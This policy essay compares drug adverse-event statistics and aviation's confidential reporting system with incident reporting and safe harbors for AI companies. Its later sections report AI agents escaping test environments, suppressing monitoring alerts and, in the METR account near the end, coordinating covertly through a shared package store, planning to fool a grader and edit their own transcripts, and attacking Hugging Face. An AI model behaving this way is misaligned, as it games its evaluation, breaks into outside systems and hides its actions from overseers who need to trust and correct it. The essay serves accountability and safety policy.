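Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug. Analysts want to know whether the drug might cause liver failure, so they sort the reports into a table.

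| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug, but only about 0.1% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

*PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 99,000) = 19.8*

If the new drug had the same share of liver failure reports as the others, the database would hold about one such report instead of 20. Statisticians call this comparison disproportionality analysis. Many prefer a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which compares reports of liver failure with reports of everything else:

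*ROR = (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (100 ÷ 98,900) = 20.2*

The two results are close because liver failure is rare in both rows. To see how much chance could have affected the result, analysts calculate a 95% interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ROR, which is 3.00, and its standard error:

*√(1/20 + 1/980 + 1/100 + 1/98,900) = 0.247*

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval of about 12 to 33. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 reports, the smallest number in the table. Even the lower end is far above 1, so chance is a poor explanation.

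A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when there are at least three reports, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Regulators call such a finding a signal and use it to decide which reports to read first. They then check the patients' histories, the timing and any other evidence.

### What the ratio cannot show

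A ratio of 20 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure 20 times more likely, because the table does not include the number of users. The 20 reports might come from 10,000 patients (one in 500) or from ten million (one in 500,000), and the PRR would be 19.8 either way. A drug that caused ten times as much of every kind of harm might have the same ratio, because every number in its row would rise in proportion.

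Publicity can change the ratio even when the danger stays the same. If a news story leads 40 more patients to report liver failure they had not reported before, the PRR rises from 19.8 to about 57. Lawsuits can have the same effect. The FDA's new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, which helps outside researchers but could also speed up this cycle of publicity and reporting.

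Another drug can hide a real signal. Suppose an older medicine, well known for damaging the liver, adds 1,900 reports of liver failure to the second row. The new drug's PRR drops to about 1.0, although nothing about that drug has changed. Analysts can remove the older medicine's reports and recalculate, but only if they notice the problem.

Finally, the patients may differ. People who take an antidepressant are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts, because they take it for depression. A high ratio could reflect the illness, the drug or both.

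### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

US regulators approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label listed the condition as a possible reaction and officials watched for it.

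By 7 July 1999, the national database of vaccine reactions held 15 reports of the condition. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that 14 to 16 of the infants who received them would develop the condition by chance within a week of a dose. The reports included only 11 such cases, so on a simple count the vaccine looked safe.

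Officials were still worried, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22, well above what would be expected by chance. The timing was also suspicious, as 13 of the 15 cases followed the first of the vaccine's three doses. Early figures from Minnesota and from a large health organisation in California also suggested an increased risk.

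On 16 July, the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine, RotaShield, while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Researchers later compared 429 affected infants in 19 states with healthy ones and found the risk was about 22 times higher from three to 14 days after the first dose. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

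The reports were enough to justify a pause, but measuring the risk required a study with a comparison group. Regulators can also do harm by reacting to every signal. After the withdrawal, the United States did not approve another rotavirus vaccine until 2006, at a time when the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries.

### Reactions that nobody reports

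The CDC was right to assume that cases were missing. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the figure ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies.

In general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. The review is 20 years old, but *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* describes underreporting as persistent and notes that many signals still begin with one clinician who decides that an event is worth reporting. Even unmistakable reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital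 settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% reached the national monitoring programme.

If doctors reported 6% of every reaction to every drug, the PRR would be unaffected, because all the numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion. But the share varies between drugs and reactions, and nobody knows it for a new drug. By the review's range, the 20 reports of liver failure could represent between about 110 and 1,000 cases.

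Researchers can estimate the gap by looking for cases themselves. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared reported reactions to two kinds of eye drops per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. Active studies are too expensive to run for every drug, but the comparison shows how sales figures can supply a rough count of use.

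### Trial reports that told FDA little

In clinical trials, FDA had the opposite problem. Its cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes the officials' audit of 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015. Of these, 54% concerned reactions that the company's own documents already listed. Only 38 reports met all three criteria for urgency: the event was serious, it was unexpected, and evidence suggested that the drug caused it. In 16 of those 38, the officials would have anticipated the event in such patients anyway. That left 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample.

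With a sample of 160, the true share of useful reports could be from about 9% to 20%. Cancer patients are often very ill, so their doctors see many alarming events unrelated to the drug, and other offices may have received better reports. But even at 20%, staff would have read four uninformative reports for each useful one. Jonathan Jarow, who led the audit, argued that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

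The FDA had already tried to fix this. According to Gouge's *Sponsor Responsibilities*, the agency once proposed requiring reports of any event whose link with the drug "cannot be ruled out", but a link can almost never be ruled out when a sick person dies. The final rule, which took effect in 2011, instead required evidence that suggests a causal link. The number of reports still rose slightly. The auditors blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability and unclear thresholds. Even with a better definition, companies had the same reason as banks to report defensively.

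The rule tells companies to judge common events as a group. In a trial with older patients, some will have heart attacks whatever they take, so one heart attack shows very little. FDA's later guidance describes a way to handle such events without revealing to the trial's staff who is taking the drug:

1. Before the trial, the company predicts how many heart attacks will occur among participants regardless of the drug.
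2. During the trial, it counts them in all groups together.
3. If the total is well above the prediction, a separate team checks how many occurred in each group.
4. If the drug group has more, the team weighs the size of the difference, the timing and whether the drug could plausibly cause heart attacks. The company reports the finding if the evidence suggests a link.

Suppose a company predicts 20 heart attacks in a drug trial. If 21 occur, it sends no urgent reports about them. If 38 occur, 28 in the drug group and 10 in a placebo group of equal size, it sends one report about the imbalance instead of 38 about individual patients. The FDA does not require the difference to be statistically significant, because a trial may be too small to establish that before more people are hurt.

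An earlier draft of the guidance, from December 2015, recommended that a dedicated committee regularly compare the groups. Companies objected that this could compromise their trials and might turn up many false differences. FDA made the arrangements more flexible in a new draft in 2021 and issued a final version in December 2025, which further reduces the need to reveal which treatment each participant received (Federal Register (2025) gives the history). It is too early to tell whether the guidance will succeed where the rule failed. Sensibly, in the draft that Gouge describes, FDA would focus on a company's process and reasoning if the two disagreed about whether an event was reportable, which should discourage defensive reporting.

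### Counting harm from AI models

Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting for AI because even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm after release. The drug method carries over quite well to some of those harms, with a particular version of a model in place of the drug and the person it harmed in place of the patient.

AI companies also have a record of how much their products are used, which drug regulators lack. Suppose users of one version of a coding agent send 30 complaints about deleted files over 50 million sessions, and users of the next version send 45 over 30 million. The rate rises from 0.6 to 1.5 complaints per million sessions, a 2.5-fold increase (95% interval about 1.6 to 4.0). A regulator that received only the complaints would see a 1.5-fold increase, from 30 to 45.

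The rates still depend on users' willingness to complain. But a company can search a random sample of sessions for deleted files and estimate how many cases its users never reported. Anthropic's scan of its test transcripts was this kind of search.

An AI company can also test causes in ways that would be unethical with a drug. The US form for drug reactions includes questions about whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned when the patient started again. An AI company can run the same request hundreds of times on the old and new versions in a copy of the user's system, where nobody gets hurt. If it first releases a new version to a random tenth of its users, the rest form a control group, which drug regulators rarely have once a medicine is on sale.

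### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug stays the same for years, but an AI company may change a model, its instructions or its safety filters every week. Suppose a fault harms one user in every million sessions and users report 6% of cases. On average, 50 million sessions would produce three reports. A chatbot with a billion sessions a week would reach that total in less than a day. A specialist assistant with 20 million sessions a week would need two and a half weeks, and by then the company might have replaced it twice. Analysts could combine reports on similar versions, but they might then miss the change that caused the fault. Reports therefore need an exact version number, just as drug reports include the manufacturing batch number.

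Users also learn new ways around a model's safeguards and share them, so a model can become more dangerous without any change by the company. Misuse is also intentional. The US drug rule covers deliberate overdoses, but people who overdose often end up in hospital, where a doctor can report what they took. A fraudster has no reason to report the model that wrote a convincing email, and the victim seldom knows which model it was, so a report of the fraud usually can't name a suspected model the way a drug report names a suspected drug. More reports of fraud with one model might also mean only that fraudsters prefer it, perhaps because it writes well.

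Comparing drugs with one another works partly because a database contains thousands of unrelated drugs. Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, and they train their models in similar ways. If every model flatters users who have delusions, for example, none will stand out. Regulators would instead have to compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't.

AI companies could also easily abuse the idea of an expected event. FDA approves a drug's label, but they write their own descriptions of what their models may do. A company could list every imaginable failure and then treat each one as expected. An AI rule that borrowed this test would need a regulator to approve the list, or would have to treat an event as unexpected if it was more severe or more specific than the one listed, as the drug rule does.

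Another difficulty, raised by Sidhu and colleagues, is how to count an incident when one model's harm is spread across many people or deployments. If 10,000 people receive the same wrong dose from the same faulty version, a health official has 10,000 people to worry about even though an engineer has only one fault to repair. The simplest answer is to file one report that gives the number affected. That number may be hard to find, because the company might not see what happened after the conversation ended. Sidhu and colleagues note that some widely spread harms can be discovered only through reports from the people affected.

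### Which AI harms suit the method

The method works best for unintended harms that are fairly common, look alike and become obvious to someone who can report them.

| Event | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes users' files | Good | Users notice, and the company can count sessions |
| A model recommends wrong doses of medicine | Good, if someone discovers the error | Similar cases can reveal a faulty version |
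| A chatbot user has a mental-health crisis | Partial | Many crises would have happened anyway |
| Hiring software treats a group unfairly | Partial | One applicant can't see the pattern |
| Someone uses a model for fraud | Poor | Victims rarely know which model it was |
| A user plans an attack | Poor | The police need a name, not a trend |
| An agent breaks into a server | Poor | One case is enough to act on |

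Mental-health crises are the hardest of these to judge. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 100 million regular users of a chatbot, that would mean about 9,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A death soon after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, unless the conversation shows that the chatbot encouraged the person. Heart attacks among older patients pose a similar problem, and a similar solution might work here. A company could predict how often its users will talk about suicide, watch for a rise after each new release, and compare users who received the release with those who had not yet received it. It should still report any conversation in which the model urged someone to die, without waiting for a trend.

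Waiting for a pattern would be a mistake when events are rare and extreme, and drug regulators don't always wait for one. Under the trial rule, a single case is enough if the event is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs, such as severe blistering of the skin. In April 2021, US agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of an unusual kind of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later, after looking for more cases and telling doctors how to treat them.

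An AI agent's break-in calls for the same speed but usually needs less statistical analysis, because the logs can show what the agent did. One case was enough to establish that OpenAI's agents had caused the Hugging Face break-in. Reports of smaller escapes might still reveal a pattern, such as one kind of test environment that agents keep getting out of. Under the drug rules, an event is not life-threatening merely because a worse version of it could have killed someone, but it can be serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent a death. These rules suggest that a regulator could collect reports of escapes that an engineer had to stop, and leave out those that would have mattered only if the agent had been more capable.

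## Protecting those who report without excusing them

Unlike a doctor reporting a drug reaction, who is usually describing someone else's product, an AI company that reports a break-in by its own agent is describing its own failure. The report can therefore help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other engineers, and this problem grows as reports improve. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 asks companies for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analyses and after-action reports, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff.

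Companies in other industries have learned to put less about their incidents in writing. After a data breach, an American company often has its lawyers direct the investigation, so that attorney-client privilege may keep the findings out of court. Some companies ask the investigators not to write a final report. This may help them in a lawsuit, but their engineers may never get a full account of what went wrong.

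A safe harbor is a rule that limits the penalties or liability of someone who reports promptly and honestly. American aviation has had one for 50 years.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that United shared the incident only within the company, but Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the airline had informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

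The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and their union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976 and soon averaged about 400 reports a month. The FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for those who reported, so the move to NASA may explain only part of the increase.

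Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and descends 500 feet too low. A report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) goes through five steps:

1. **Submission.** The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened. A strip at the top of the form contains the pilot's name and address.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, without naming the pilot.
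3. **Questions.** An analyst may telephone the pilot for more detail, which would be impossible with an anonymous tip.
4. **Removal of names.** NASA returns the dated strip to the pilot as proof of filing, deletes its own copy of the pilot's details and destroys the original report.
5. **Publication.** NASA adds selected reports to a public database. Fewer than 20% of reports get that far, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

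The pilot gets two protections. First, the FAA cannot use the report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish the pilot. Second, if the FAA discovers the mistake in another way, for example from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
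- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA does not keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential. It forwards crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The second protection, from penalties, also covers only those the FAA imposes, so an injured passenger can still sue.

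### What the aviation system has achieved

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and almost 2.07 million from 1976 through 2023. It issued 7,436 safety alerts in that period, or one for every 278 reports. Many alerts lead to small repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement there for part of their route.

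In an interview with NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, Connell said pilots' reports to the system had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during takeoff, landing and other critical parts of a flight. Connell also said NASA had handled its first million reports without revealing a reporter's identity.

These figures don't show how many accidents the system has prevented. American flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation equipment and training have also improved. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. A rise in reports about one hazard may only mean that more pilots chose to write about it. There is better evidence that people will admit mistakes in large numbers if they trust the recipient and expect some protection.

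Even a well-used reporting system can fail to prevent a disaster. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, found that people filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Flight-tracking data showed 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year, so many of the closest encounters apparently went unreported. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time.

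Price also found that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. A promise not to fine people does little to reassure a controller who expects a manager to punish them in other ways.

### Protections for AI and cyber reports

AI companies have much weaker protection than pilots. The table compares the aviation system with the main rules that might apply to them.

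| Rule | Protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Hides the reporter's name and waives some FAA penalties | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and private lawsuits |
| California SB 53, company reports | Exempts reports from public-records requests | Lawsuits and state enforcement |
| California SB 53, employees | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report certain dangers | Other staff and smaller dangers |
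| EU NIS2 | Reporting does not itself increase a company's liability | Liability for the incident |
| US cyber-information-sharing law of 2015 | Bars lawsuits over sharing technical details of a threat | Lawsuits over the attack itself |
| CIRCIA, once its final rule applies | Keeps the report out of court | The original logs and emails |

SB 53's exemption prevents journalists and competitors from getting a company's incident report through a public-records request, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding documents in a lawsuit. California's emergency office can also pass reports to other agencies. A large developer that reports promptly avoids a fine of up to $1 million but gets no leniency for whatever caused the incident.

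SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee who made the report every month on any investigation.

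Such a channel matters most when a company decides not to report, because employees may be the only other people who know. But SB 53 would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who went to the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The police are not on the law's list of recipients, and a plan to attack a school would not usually meet its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026, are broader in one way, because they protect anyone, whatever their job, who learns of a breach of the Act through work and reports it properly.

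### The cyber-information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical details of cyber threats with each other and the government. A company that follows the law's procedures cannot be sued for sharing them. The information is also exempt from public-records requests, and officials generally may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

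If an AI agent broke into a hospital through an unknown flaw, this law would probably protect the developer when it described the flaw and the agent's method. The law would be less likely to cover an explanation of why the developer's monitoring had failed, because that is not a technical detail of a threat. The law also would not stop the hospital from suing over the break-in.

Companies cannot count on even this limited protection, because Congress keeps renewing the law for short periods. It expired during the 2025 government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), and has lapsed again since, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections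 through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision about speech. Paul has accused the cybersecurity agency CISA of censorship, so the dispute over officials flagging election posts may be delaying the renewal of a law about cyberattacks. Companies can still share information if the law lapses, but their lawyers have good reason to advise waiting.

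### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. About two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all related materials, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena in August. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers unlawful.

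The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state cites the company's own publications, including one disclosing that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and another finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint also reveals that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

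OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in.

This case shows that a company can announce an incident, let outsiders investigate and still end up in court, where the other side can quote its reports. It does not show that OpenAI's disclosure caused the suit. Hugging Face had discovered the attack and told OpenAI about it, so the news would probably have come out anyway. The state's claims also concern the testing and the company's promises, not its decision to disclose.

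California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and the court has not yet ruled. If the state is right, OpenAI's public reports were much less complete than they seemed, and a safe harbor for those reports would have rewarded OpenAI for incomplete disclosure.

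A safe harbor limited to SB 53 would not have prevented this suit. The break-in apparently fell below that law's reporting threshold, and the state sued under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. To reassure a company in OpenAI's position, a safe harbor would have to limit claims under many other laws, which is why the idea is controversial.

### The case for a safe harbor

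GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. The main argument for them is that companies hold nearly all the evidence. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and harms nobody, outsiders may never find out, so a penalty for not reporting may do little to deter companies from staying silent.

An example with invented numbers shows how a company might compare the costs of reporting an incident and not reporting it. If it doesn't report the incident, there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers it and the company pays a $1 million penalty. Reporting it would raise the company's chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by one percentage point.

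| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20% × $1 million = $200,000 |
| Report, with no safe harbor | 1% × $50 million = $500,000 |
| Report, if a safe harbor cuts the added risk to 0.2% | 0.2% × $50 million = $100,000 |

The company saves $300,000 by staying silent if there is no safe harbor, but saves $100,000 by reporting if there is one. The example leaves out the extra damages a jury might award for a cover-up and the value an honest company places on warning others, both of which favour reporting.

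Lawmakers could instead raise the penalty. In this example, a penalty above $2.5 million would make silence more expensive than reporting, without taking anything away from victims. But a high penalty also encourages companies to report every doubtful event, as it does with banks. A safe harbor is therefore most useful for near misses and contained escapes, which outsiders are unlikely to discover and which have few or no victims who need the evidence.

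A pilot could cover only those events and end after two years unless lawmakers renewed it. They could then check whether companies reported sooner and how many reports contained information new to the authorities.

### The case against one

Companies are in a different position from pilots. NASA said in a federal filing that the reports it receives come from individuals, not businesses. Pilots who lose their licence also lose their livelihood, and those who hide a hazard may later die from it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can treat a fine as a business expense, and other people may suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

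Removing names also gives little protection in a small industry. Readers can't identify one pilot among hundreds of thousands from a report about a misread instrument, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a reader could probably guess which one was involved if several hundred agents attacked a software platform. A developer that relied on anonymity would therefore leave out details that could identify it.

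A system closer to aviation's would let individual engineers report near misses to an independent body, which would call them with questions and then delete their names. This would suit engineers who worry about a weak safeguard but do not think their employer has broken the law. But if only five people worked on a test, their managers could often tell who reported it, so the engineers would also need protection against retaliation.

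A safe harbor could also deprive victims of evidence. Services Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it. If a law had kept that notice and the logs out of court, the agency might have had no way to prove a claim for its costs. The aviation system is not a precedent for such a rule, because it excludes accidents and does not restrict private lawsuits.

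Finally, confidential reporting can hide a pattern. The public knew of only a few incidents at OpenAI before California revealed that there had been more than 80 losses of control. These incidents may vary greatly in severity, but a customer or another regulator would draw different conclusions from 80 than from a few. Secrecy between agencies can have the same effect. Before the 2025 collision near Washington, records of close calls were held in several systems with different access rules, and Price found that the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data.

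### Compromises

As a middle option between full immunity and none, lawmakers could protect the report but not the facts behind it. Suppose a company reports that an engineer saw an alert and ignored it. A plaintiff could not show the jury that report but could still obtain the alert and question the engineer. CIRCIA takes this approach. It keeps out of court a company's report and any documents the company created solely to prepare it, but not records that existed for other reasons.

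This design works only if companies keep their records, so it needs rules on what they must preserve. GovAI also recommends such rules. The aviation rule goes further by barring the FAA from using anything it derives from a report. Applying that rule to AI companies would be risky, because a company could put damaging facts in a report and then argue that regulators had learned them only from the report. Even CIRCIA's narrower approach may not fully reassure a company, since a regulator who has read the report knows which records to ask for. An American law also could not bind a court in Australia.

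Protection could depend on how quickly and fully a company reports. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it, so it would have missed a ten-day limit like the FAA's. Anthropic would have met that limit, since it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. But the FAA's limit can also run from when a pilot should have known of a violation. On that test, Anthropic would have had to show that it could not reasonably have found the tip in the 72 days before it did. Unlike most reporting deadlines, this one would push companies to detect incidents quickly.

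If protection ends at a fixed deadline, a company that misses the deadline gains nothing by reporting a day later. Protection could instead shrink gradually the longer the company waits. It could also cover only the incidents that the company describes, so a company that reported three escapes and concealed a fourth would have no protection for the fourth.

**Recklessness.** A safe harbor should exclude companies that knew of a serious risk and consciously ignored it, but this can be hard to establish. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A court could take years to decide whether such a failure was reckless or an honest mistake, and a company needs to know sooner than that whether it is safe to report. The law could therefore presume that a prompt report qualifies for protection unless the government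 proves recklessness. It could also exclude every incident that causes death or serious injury, much as the aviation system excludes accidents, so that the worst cases would not require a dispute over the company's state of mind.

If the law set a date for publishing lessons from incident reports, neither the agency that collects them nor an embarrassed company could keep delaying publication. NASA has published lessons from pilots' reports in a monthly newsletter since 1979. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to publish anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027. AI changes a lot in a year, and the first edition may contain very little because few incidents meet the state's definition. A quarterly summary that included near misses would be more useful. It could give the number of escapes, the safeguards that failed and the fixes that worked,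 while leaving out unfixed flaws and victims' names.

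## What the authority does after a report arrives

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public in July 2026, according to officials quoted in an article on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. More than four months later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
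|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face break-in |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces that its models broke into three organisations |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in |
| October | The Commission confirms that it has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
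| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open within weeks |

An investigation can reasonably take months, especially when the investigators gained their powers only after the event. But the authority may need to act within hours of a report, for instance if the flaw that an agent used can still be exploited.

### From acknowledgement to publication

The table follows a report of an agent's break-in through the body that receives it.

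| Step | What the authority does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Confirms receipt and names a contact | Someone on duty at all hours |
| Triage | Decides how urgent the report is | Staff who can read an agent's logs |
| Request for evidence | Asks for logs and tells the company to keep them | Power to demand documents, and secure storage |
| Warning | Alerts victims and anyone else with the same flaw | Contacts at CERTs and permission to share |
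| Investigation | Establishes what happened and why | Engineers who have trained or tested models |
| Fixes | Agrees or orders changes, then checks them | Power to restrict a model, and staff who can test it |
| Publication | Tells other developers what went wrong | People who can remove secrets but keep the lesson |

Suppose two reports arrive on the same morning. In the first, 300 agents broke into a software company last month, but the developer has shut them down and the company has repaired the flaw. In the second, one agent copied a password from a hospital's server, and nobody knows whether the password still works. Staff should start with the hospital because it may still be in danger, even though the first report sounds more alarming.

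### Staff and powers

The AI Office has the widest powers of the bodies that receive frontier-AI reports. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the office can demand documents, test a model or have outsiders test it, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU, and impose fines. It can also fine a company for giving a misleading or incomplete answer. Before ordering changes, the office normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

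The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A panel of independent scientists advises the office. If a majority of the panel votes to send an alert about a model, the office can respond by questioning the developer or testing the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

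California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It runs a 24-hour warning centre and includes the state's cybersecurity centre, so it can probably get an urgent message to a hospital or police force quickly. But SB 53 does not let it test a model or order a repair, and only the attorney general can take a developer to court. It is unclear how many of the office's staff could interpret an AI agent's transcript.

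Several US federal bodies share the work. CISA coordinates the response to cyberattacks, NIST writes standards and has a centre that tests AI models, the NSA has a new centre for AI security, and the FBI investigates crimes. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cites the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing US incident-response plans. CISA has rehearsed incidents with AI companies and planned to turn the lessons into a playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. These bodies have plenty of technical skill, but none has a general power to demand a developer's logs after an escape unless investigators suspect a crime.

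### What METR found at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face break-in came from METR, a private AI safety organisation that OpenAI invited in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results.

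OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a known flaw in a program. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The investigators reconstructed what happened next:

1. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could have exploited the flaw. Agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.
2. On 8 July, agents that should have been isolated discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
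3. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not dare submit them, because they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in this way.
4. They organised large projects to fool the scoring program or change their own transcripts. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.
5. On 11 July, one of these projects grew into the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part. They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

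OpenAI had never built the check that the agents expected, so the agents could apparently have cheated without attacking anyone. Other developers can immediately take precautions based on the account by isolating shared software stores and removing impossible tasks from tests.

The investigators had good access to the evidence within their scope. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. When they pointed out that the first sets of data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

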